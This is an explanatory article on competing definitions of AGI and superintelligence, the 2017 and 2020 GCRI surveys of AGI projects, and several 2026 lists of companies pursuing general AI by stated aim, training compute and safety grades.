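# Projects to Build General AI: How Many There Are, Whether They Will Go On to Superintelligence, and How Soon

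## What counts as general AI, superintelligence and a project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle many different kinds of task, as people can. Most AI has been narrow. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do very little else. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that goes far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Several large AI companies and many smaller groups say they are trying to build AGI. How many such projects exist, whether they would stop at human level, and when they might succeed all depend on what counts as AGI, and people in the field use the term in quite different ways.

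*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term as the title for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. A small research community formed around the idea but never settled on one definition. According to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), many of its members see AGI as simply the original "AI", with the "G" added to distinguish it from work on single problems.

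### Four thresholds for AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier definitions of AGI or similar concepts. They range from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a test of whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Four definitions, including the paper's own, show how widely the thresholds differ.

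Goertzel (2014) sets the lowest bar for general AI in *Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve "a variety of goals" and perform varied tasks across different contexts and environments. This definition doesn't refer to human performance. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) point out in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that an AI could therefore be general without being highly sophisticated, although generality requires some sophistication. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued similarly in 2023 that that year's language models already were AGI because of the range of topics, tasks and languages they could handle.

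In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is much more demanding, because the system has to work largely on its own and do better than people at paid work, where a single task can take weeks. It is unclear whether the definition covers manual labour, which makes up a great deal of paid work and would require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They also see a problem in tying AGI to economic value, because laws or customers might keep a system out of most jobs even if it could do them. In their view, demonstrating the ability should be enough.

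OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Other definitions are more economic. *AGI*, a brief from METR, which evaluates AI models, lists definitions based on $100 billion in profits or on 10% growth of the world economy.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. They grade performance against adults who have the relevant skill; for English writing, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. They also separate narrow systems from general ones.

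| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems, as rated in the 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowd work by people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
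| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

An AI earns a grade as a general system if it reaches that grade on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues did not fix the share of tasks required, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. The AI must be able to learn new skills but need not perform physical tasks. On this scale, "Competent AGI" matches many of the older definitions, but OpenAI's threshold is closer to "Virtuoso AGI", so two people who speak of AGI may mean systems two grades apart. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that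 the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of breadth instead.

The fourth definition also comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system about as intelligent as a single person, meaning median human level on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with "Competent AGI", although that level compares AI with adults who have the relevant skill. Most adults cannot program at all, so matching the median adult at programming takes almost no ability, far less than matching the median adult who can program. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

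*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. For practical purposes this seems too strong, because researchers can pick a group and test it. But a claim about human-level AI is incomplete until someone names the group. Unless a source sets another bar, AGI below means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person.

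### Superintelligence and the Legg-Hutter score

Morris and colleagues call a general system superintelligent when it outperforms every individual human across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an ASI outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 experts, the ASI would do the equivalent of more than 200,000 years of skilled work within about a year.

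The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so without this limit the standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of experts could match any ASI by building one first and letting it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a different test, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They judged this standard to be higher still, possibly by a lot, and set it aside. A system that worked at expert level in every field, but no better, would fall between their AGI and their ASI, so a system can go well beyond AGI without being superintelligent.

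They think of intelligence as a continuum, so neither term has a sharp boundary. The idea comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter sought a measure that would apply to any machine. An IQ score was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people, and a similar score for machines would shift as technology advanced and the spread of their abilities changed. Legg and Hutter started from a theme they found in many existing definitions, which MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

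The score works roughly as follows. An agent acts in some environment, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as an animal trainer uses food, because one cannot assume that a machine understands what it is told. Now place the agent in every environment that a computer program could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a world with other agents in it, and note the total reward that it can expect in each. The score is the sum of these results, with more weight on simpler environments:

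Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is each environment in turn, V is the expected reward, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long thus counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

On this scale, AGI is a region around the score of a typical person and ASI is a region well above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score by definition. Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because both are uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to make sense of the idea that one system can be more generally intelligent than another, with human level as one stretch of a longer scale. They say they do not use it literally. This does not establish that moving up the scale would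 be quick or cheap, and they discuss four possible pathways separately.

The measure itself is also open to doubt. It favors simple environments on the basis of Occam's razor, a justification that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for AI that has to be useful in this one. A single number also hides how uneven abilities are, which matters a great deal in current systems.

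### One system under different definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged" because the systems do very well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Such a system might be better than expert mathematicians at proving theorems, and about as good as a typical person at most short tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining a tax form. But when it has to run an office project over several weeks, it might lose track of earlier decisions, so that a colleague has to check everything. This example is plausible, since Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers, among recent results, and also note that current models are clearly weak at robust planning and at tasks with very long contexts.

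This system is almost certainly AGI under Goertzel's definition, because it pursues many goals in many settings. It does not qualify under OpenAI's Charter, because much paid work consists of long projects, a system that needs constant checking is hardly autonomous, and few people earn their living by proving theorems. METR's own definition excludes it even more clearly, because METR reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects lasting months.

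The two Google DeepMind definitions are harder to apply. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, the system is superhuman in mathematics, but its letters, though as good as a typical person's, may be worse than the median skilled writer's. If the same is true of most other tasks, the system as a whole is only "Emerging AGI". Genewein and colleagues propose a comparison with the median person, and the system could well pass that test. The result still depends on how tasks are weighted. If each type of task counts once, long projects are a small minority, but if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them, the system may fail.

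Burnell and colleagues would test the system on ten cognitive faculties and plot its position among human test-takers on each one, rather than give a single verdict. The system would probably score near the top in reasoning and below the median in executive functions, which include planning. They consider a score below the median in even one faculty a significant weakness, likely to make a system struggle with at least some real-world work.

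People can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether AGI has arrived. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI, noting that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. That comparison is informative about coding but leaves open whether Claude meets the standard in OpenAI's Charter. Wang regards all announcements that AGI has been achieved, or will be by a certain year, as personal opinions as long as there is no common definition.

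### The objection to AGI as a goal

Some researchers would prefer to give up general AI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus" and so discourages people from discussing what they want from AI. They describe this as one of six traps. In another, incentives lead researchers to adopt goals with little scientific or social justification, and one of their examples is OpenAI's economic definition. They object to the Legg-Hutter approach because they think any definition of intelligence contains a judgement about which abilities are desirable, and the mathematics makes that judgement look neutral. They recommend many specific goals instead of a single vague one.

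This is hard to dismiss as advice on how to choose research goals, and the example above supports it, but the companies have already chosen their goals. OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) still mentions possible collaboration with "other AGI efforts", even though heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the document as less concerned with AGI than the Charter was. Anyone who wants to know who is building AGI has to follow the projects' own use of the word and check what each means by it.

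### What projects predict, want and can do

An AGI project is an organisation or team working towards AGI that outsiders can identify from public information. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project if it called itself an AGI project or did research and development on something that qualifies as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. They separately listed groups that announced a focus on AGI but showed little other sign of working on it.

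A project that predicts superintelligence does not necessarily plan to build it. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by a group of Google DeepMind researchers, examines how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence and concludes that nobody can rule out further acceleration. The paper is weak evidence about what Google DeepMind intends, because people who expect superintelligence may either work towards it or hope to prevent it. Nor does a plan to build AGI imply a prediction about when it will arrive or who will build it. In its Charter, OpenAI commits itself to trying to build AGI, but it calls the timeline uncertain and would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to get there.

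Public statements are also an imperfect guide to a project's aims. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded a goal only if the project or a member of its team had stated it explicitly. Most of the corporations in their survey did not name profit as a goal, so the data do not list it for them, but Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that it may still be one.

Whether a project could build AGI or ASI depends on the talent of its staff, its funding and computing power, the quality of its management, and above all whether its technical approach can work, which experts dispute. Projects often do not publish these details. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore did not try to measure this ability. They instead recorded each project's size, a rough proxy that they thought might be misleading.

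## How the projects were counted in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to humanity as a whole, made the first attempt to list every AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the survey for GCRI and identified 72. Most of the increase came from a wider search, and the number of active projects had barely changed.

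Earlier surveys of the field had compared technical designs and discussed selected examples. Baum wanted a complete list, with the facts policymakers need, such as which countries' laws would apply to a project and whether it worked on safety. The number of projects was also of interest, partly because in one model of competition between AGI developers, more competitors meant more danger. GCRI's *November Newsletter* says the 99-page paper took several months of work.

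### How GCRI found and selected projects

According to GCRI's summary of the 2017 survey, Baum looked for projects in 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences and two online lists of projects. Baum also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, drew on prior knowledge and followed up leads from these sources.

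For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues used the same methods, read the newer issues and proceedings, and added three sources. These were Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a website where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They searched only in English, used only public information, and collected most of it between June and September 2020.

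Projects to simulate whole brains counted as AGI projects, because a working simulation would have general intelligence. Groups that worked only on related hardware or on safety did not count. MIRI, for example, appears in an appendix of other notable projects because it studied how to make advanced AI safe and was not trying to build it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues' most consequential selection rule excluded projects that did only deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) or related work, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Too many groups worked on deep learning to examine one by one, and including them all would mostly have shown that deep learning was popular. Experts also disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI.

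A project counted as active if it had produced a public update, such as a research paper, a blog post or a revised website, within a three-year period. The period was 2015 to 2017 for the 2017 count and 2018 to 2020 for the 2020 count. The update did not have to show progress towards AGI, because a project might keep its research private.

The total of 72 includes any project that was active at some point in a three-year period, so the number active on any given day was probably lower. It includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber closed in 2020. It also includes Astrum, a Canadian company whose founder had taken a job elsewhere, possibly leaving it without any full-time staff.

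### The seven attributes

Both surveys describe each project by the same seven attributes. The categories below are those of the 2020 survey.

| Attribute | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Type of institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation (one that sells shares to the public), none |
| Open-source code | Yes, on request, no |
| Military connections | Yes, no, unspecified |
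| Nationality | One lead country, plus any partner countries |
| Stated goals | Animal welfare, ecocentric, humanitarian, intellectual, profit, transhumanist, unspecified |
| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified |
| Size | Five bands, from about 5 or fewer full-time staff to about 50 or more |

A project could have two types of institution and any number of goals. The "intellectual" goal covers both building AGI as an achievement and using it to gain knowledge. The "transhumanist" goal is to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any military connection they could find, even a grant for basic research with no intended military use.

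Some of these codes required a good deal of interpretation. DeepMind, for instance, named climate change as an application of its work, which could indicate either an ecocentric or a humanitarian goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues chose humanitarian because DeepMind had described climate change as one of the challenges facing humanity. They advise readers to interpret the data on goals more loosely than the rest.

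### From 45 projects to 72

Of Baum's 45 projects, 33 were still active in 2020 and 12 had stopped. Fitzgerald and colleagues added 39 projects that were not on Baum's list, which brought the total to 72. But 24 of these 39 had already been active in 2017, and Baum had missed them. They also found one project, BasicAI, that had been active in 2017 and had since stopped. The corrected total for 2017 is therefore:

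45 + 24 + 1 = 70

By 2020, 13 of the 70 had stopped (Baum's 12 and BasicAI) and 57 had continued. Another 15 had started:

70 − 13 + 15 = 72

The published total rose by 27 projects between 2017 and 2020. The wider search accounts for 25 of these, and the field itself grew by only two. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 14 of their 39 additions through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. Using only Baum's methods, they would have found the other 13, which would have made the 2020 total 46, one more than Baum counted in 2017.

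However, the figure of 70 relies on hindsight, because six of those projects had no visible public presence in 2017. Their websites went online later, and Fitzgerald and colleagues learned from the sites or from other information that the work had begun by 2017. Some projects may have kept quiet on purpose while they developed their technology, and others may have been slow to set up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not make the same correction for 2020, because projects that were hidden then had yet to appear, but they suggest that there may have been about six.

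A fairer comparison would leave the six out of the 2017 count. That gives 64 visible projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020, an increase of 12.5%. This is more than the increase in the corrected totals but far less than the 60% increase in the published totals.

The net change was only two projects, but almost a fifth of the projects active in 2017 had stopped by 2020. Many of these were academic projects that depended on one person. The leader of SNePS, a project at the State University of New York at Buffalo with publications going back to 1969, had retired. The leaders of several others had moved to companies or to new projects. Maluuba, a corporate project, dissolved after Microsoft bought it.

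### What changed and what the wider search added

To separate changes in the field from changes in the method, Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their 2020 coding rules to three sets of projects: Baum's original 45, the 70 they now knew to have been active in 2017, and the 72 active in 2020. The first two columns below differ because the later search found projects that Baum's had missed, while differences between the last two reflect changes in the field from 2017 to 2020.

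| Number of projects | Baum's list, 2017 | Corrected list, 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At least partly in a private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in an academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| With open-source code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| With military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| With humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| With intellectual goals | 23 | 28 | 26 |
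| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Small | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The most striking difference between the two published surveys is the shift from universities to companies, but the corrected list shows that private companies were already ahead in 2017. Academic projects outnumbered private corporate ones by almost two to one on Baum's list, while private corporate projects led by an even larger ratio in 2020. Baum had relied heavily on journals and conferences, where academics publish, and had not searched Crunchbase, where start-ups have profiles. But the fall in academic projects from 21 to 15 is real.

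The same is true of goals. Humanitarian goals were the most common in 2020, and they already led intellectual goals by 33 to 28 on the corrected 2017 list, although intellectual goals were the most common on Baum's original list. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the changes over time as small compared with the differences between the surveys.

Baum had missed many small projects but apparently no large ones. Of the 39 additions, 25 were small and only two reached the middle size band. If progress depends mainly on the largest projects, the first survey already gave a fairly good picture of the projects that mattered.

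### The projects active in 2020

Each of the 72 projects counts once in the total, though the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Thirty were small, and some of these were one person's hobby. The four large ones were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic projects in Lausanne that simulated brains, and Blue Brain's immediate aim was a detailed simulation of a mouse brain.

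The projects were also not all independent of one another. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and Henry Markram had started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Marcus Hutter, who led the project on AIXI, was on leave from his university to work at DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues stress that the total of 72 is a lower bound on the number of projects. However, it is probably higher than the number of separate attempts to build AGI.

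Teams in the United States led 32 projects, teams in China five and teams in the United Kingdom four. China took part in nine projects altogether, six of which also involved the United States, so there was little sign in the data of a contest between the two countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 37 countries in all, but 19 of them had participants in the Human Brain Project, and six, including Spain and Denmark, were counted only because of it.

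Nine projects had military connections. Most were academic groups funded to do basic research by agencies such as the US Office of Naval Research. Two had more practical connections. Cycorp, which makes the reasoning system Cyc, had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military, and a company that grew out of the Soar project advertised military applications. Fitzgerald and colleagues could rule out military connections for only two projects and could not tell for the other 61. They found no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, but their sources would not have shown a secret programme.

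Thirty-eight projects stated humanitarian goals and 26 stated intellectual ones, with some stating both. Eighteen had no identifiable goal. Goals differed by type of institution, with 26 of the 45 corporate projects stating humanitarian goals and 12 of the 15 academic projects stating intellectual ones.

Fitzgerald and colleagues rated 18 projects as active on safety, 12 as moderate and 4 as dismissive. They found too little information to judge the remaining 38, some of which may have worked on safety privately. Projects earned the "active" rating in very different ways. DeepMind and OpenAI did joint research on long-term safety, while Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, described its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Fewer than 18 projects, then, were probably doing substantial safety research.

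### Profit from unfinished AGI

Only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to companies. The surveys use the term "profit-R&D synergy" for circumstances in which long-term research and development on AGI delivers short-term profits. Baum was more interested in this synergy than in whether companies wanted profit. A company with this synergy can use the profits to pay for its research. It also has more to lose from regulation, so it may be less willing to accept restrictions.

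Some projects hoped to profit from their work before reaching AGI. Scott Phoenix of Vicarious, an AI company in San Francisco, expected "plenty of value created in the interim", and the company AGi3 already sold a conversational assistant. But the Ukrainian project WILLIAM warned that pursuing short-term profits would hold back long-term work on AGI.

The number of private corporate projects rose from 32 to 39, which could be evidence of growing synergy. Fitzgerald and colleagues are cautious about this because rising interest in AI of every kind could have produced the same increase. They report hints of synergy, but much less than companies had found in some other types of AI. Their data could not have shown much more, since they did not record any project's revenue or how much of it came from work on AGI.

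### Projects that used the label without doing the work

The separate list contained 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little work on it. Most came from Crunchbase and GitHub. They included several chatbots, a program that played checkers, collections of reading material and a company that offered to develop medical treatments with AGI but had no working website. Some may have done real work privately, but others may have used the term to attract attention, which would mean that "AGI" had commercial value as a label by 2020.

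With these projects included, the total would have been 111. The count depends heavily on how much evidence of real work one requires, and Fitzgerald and colleagues had to judge this separately for each project.

### What the surveys recorded as a goal

Neither survey shows how many projects were trying to build superintelligence. Fitzgerald and colleagues define a stated goal as what a project wants to accomplish with its AGI, or what it intends to program the AGI to pursue. Their six goal categories describe a purpose or a beneficiary, not how capable the system should be. A project trying to build superintelligence could qualify for the survey, but the coding did not distinguish it from one that aimed only for human-level AI.

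The descriptions of individual projects show differences that the categories in the data leave out. Two of the projects listed as humanitarian are Big Mother, a British nonprofit that aimed to build a "super-intelligent machine" owned by all of humanity, and CommAI, a Facebook project to build general-purpose agents that would help people in daily life. Those listed as unspecified include AGI Brain, an Iranian project to build a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can, and OpenCog, which aimed for general intelligence "at the human level and beyond".

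Other projects also aimed beyond human level. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo hoped to surpass the capability of the human brain around 2030, and AGI Laboratory, an American company, had a project called Mediated Artificial Superintelligence. Adding up such cases would not give a reliable share of the 72 projects, because Fitzgerald and colleagues collected these descriptions for other reasons and did not look for a target level of capability in every project. Counting the projects they coded as transhumanist would not give that share either. They gave Brain2Bot that code, for example, because it wanted to build AI companions with intuition and emotion, which need not be superintelligent.

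We therefore cannot tell from the surveys whether projects became more ambitious between 2017 and 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues changed 46 data points for the projects that Baum had already covered, but only four of these changes recorded a real change in a project's stated goals. The other changes to goals applied stricter coding rules or corrected mistakes. This suggests that existing projects rarely changed what they said AGI was for. But a project could have raised its target from human-level AI to superintelligence and still been coded the same way, provided it still said the result would benefit humanity.

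### What the method missed

Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. The warning was well founded, because today's most general AI systems all rely on deep learning. Their survey includes OpenAI and DeepMind, the two laboratories that turned out to matter most at the time, but only because both openly said they were trying to build AGI. Many of the other entries are cognitive architectures, which are models of how the parts of a mind fit together. Soar, which dates from 1981, and the Cyc project, which dates from 1984, each count as much as OpenAI.

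The seven attributes also gave little indication of which projects were making progress. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, shortly before the data collection began. The survey's entry on OpenAI covers its mission, its legal structure and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, but does not mention GPT-3. The indicators of size include staff, funding and publications but not computing power, although developing large language models takes a great deal of it.

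*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, May 2023) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as leading companies with the stated goal of building AGI. Anthropic started in 2021, so no search in 2020 could have found it. Even a carefully researched list of projects in this field can be missing a major developer within a year.

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none, which they considered notable given the companies' resources. The finding seems reasonable as a description of what was public in 2020. Alibaba's laboratories worked on separate problems such as speech, vision and city management, and Amazon's AI group showed no sign of working on AGI. The evidence was weaker for Apple, which is known for secrecy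 and published very little. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that Apple might have had a project they could not see.

The finding was a poor guide to what these companies could do later. A company with skilled researchers, data and computing power can move from narrow AI to general AI without starting from nothing, and both Alibaba and Amazon have since released general-purpose models. Baum had recognised that although all six China-based projects in the 2017 survey were small, some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly. The same reasoning applied to companies that had no AGI project.

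Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, was the most important omission. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew that it had worked with DeepMind on AGI but left it out because it concentrated on narrow AI. They included Tencent AI Lab, even though its website did not mention AGI as a research interest, because Tencent had said that a game-playing program would help it advance towards AGI. Google Brain's researchers had helped to invent the transformer in 2017, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

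## Who is trying to build general AI in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated GCRI's survey since 2020, when it found 72 active projects. Researchers have instead published shorter lists for other purposes. *Pathways to AGI*, for instance, traces how a handful of leading developers arrived at their current products. The research group Epoch AI records the revenue, staff and computing power of companies near the frontier, but it has no formal criteria for including one.

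Three other lists have rules clear enough to compare. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* names companies that have explicitly said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence. Epoch AI also looks for models trained with at least 10^25 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades leading AI companies on how responsibly they develop their systems.

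| Rule | Source | Count | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it intends to build AGI or superintelligence | Aguirre, early 2025 | 9 | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, xAI, Zhipu |
| Has trained a model with at least 10^25 operations | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | 12 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |
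| Has a grade in a leading safety index | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu |

Six companies appear on all three lists: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, is on none of them, although it now has the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The lists disagree partly because they date from different times, but much of the disagreement comes from their rules for inclusion.

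### Stated aims

Aguirre's rule is the closest to GCRI's because it is based on what an organisation says it is trying to do, but applying it still takes some judgement. Aguirre includes Anthropic while noting that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI, prefers "powerful AI", and had not explicitly said he wanted to build it. A strict reading would exclude Anthropic and leave eight companies. However, Schuett and colleagues had already counted Anthropic among the companies with the goal of building AGI in 2023, and few people in the field would leave it out.

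The list also needs updating. GCRI found no sign of an AGI project at Amazon in 2020, but Amazon had an AGI research laboratory by 2025. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a research group called Seed that says it is looking for new approaches to general intelligence, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has called AGI the company's goal. Adding these four companies and two start-ups described below, Reflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence, raises the count from nine to 15. All 15 have enough money or famous enough founders to attract attention, and a search as thorough as GCRI's would almost certainly find dozens of smaller projects.

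### Training compute

The threshold of 10^25 operations comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this poses a systemic risk. To find such models, Epoch AI went through the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough chips, then checked leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It found 33 from 12 developers. When a developer had published too little about a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimated it from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not confidently rule out another 22 models.

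Heavy use of computation does not show that an organisation wants to build AGI. Aramco, which has one model on the list, is Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Nvidia mainly sells chips. Inflection's founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. The list also omits DeepSeek and Alibaba, although both have said they aim to build AGI. DeepSeek was not far from the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached only 130 days earlier.

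The count is also sensitive to the threshold. If Epoch AI had set it three times higher, at 3 × 10^25, only six developers would have remained, and they are the same six that appear on all three lists. At 10^26 there would have been two, xAI with Grok-3 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI describes the Claude figure as speculative. (Several models on the list, including OpenAI's o3, have no numerical estimate at all.)

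The largest training runs now far exceed the threshold. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or 94 times the European threshold. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more developers every year, even if the newcomers get no closer to the leaders.

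### Safety indexes, pledges and laws

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, chose companies that had deployed the most capable models, or had once done so and were still investing in new ones. It relied partly on the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research. Under the institute's rules, the list must also include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, a French company, is new to this edition. Aguirre runs the institute, so its list and his are not fully independent, which may help explain why they share eight of their nine names.

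Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all received failing grades. Companies are graded whether or not they have made any promises, so counting only those that have gives a different group. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish plans for managing severe risks. The signatories included IBM and Samsung, which few people would call AGI projects, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek.

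Projects could also be counted by their developers' legal duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, the strictest part of California's new AI safety law applies to a developer that has trained or is training a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, possibly including that of major investors. Whether this part of the law covers a start-up with no sales could therefore depend on who owns it, regardless of what it is trying to build.

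### AGI in company filings

Companies that mention AGI in their official filings may be easier to count, and misleading statements there can have legal consequences. WPXI's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) reports that The Motley Fool, an investment advice company, found 29 companies that had used AGI-related language in filings with the US securities regulator since January 2023. Of these, 21 had started after June 2025.

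Mentions of AGI in company filings are a poor guide to who is trying to build it. The Motley Fool also looked at the 2026 annual reports of 515 large American-listed companies and found that 437 mentioned AI but only Meta used AGI-related language. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were among the 515 and did not use it, though all three have AGI projects. In the wider set of filings, 14 companies described AGI as an opportunity and six described it as a risk, but a company can do either without trying to build it.

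Meta's filings contain evidence that it aims to build superintelligence. Its 2026 annual report defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, and in an earnings release filed in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was "excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". Finding this evidence requires reading the filings, because a count of how often these terms appear would not distinguish Meta's statement from another company's warning about AGI.

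### The main developers

The table covers the established companies that have stated an AGI aim, plus Mistral. A model is closed if people can use it only through the developer's own service or a partner's.

| Developer | Backing | Openness | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside investors, including Microsoft | Mostly closed; released the open-weight gpt-oss in 2025 | Highest estimated training compute |
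| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Best models closed, smaller ones open | One of the five developers with the most computing power |
| Anthropic | Outside investors, including Amazon and Google | Closed | Highest score on two capability indexes |
| Meta | Its own business | Has released many open-weight models | One of the five with the most computing power |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | Mostly closed; some older models open | One of the five with the most computing power |
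| Microsoft | Its own business | Small models open | No model on Epoch AI's 2025 list |
| Amazon | Its own business | Released the open-weight Ergo in December 2026 | Best American open-weight model |
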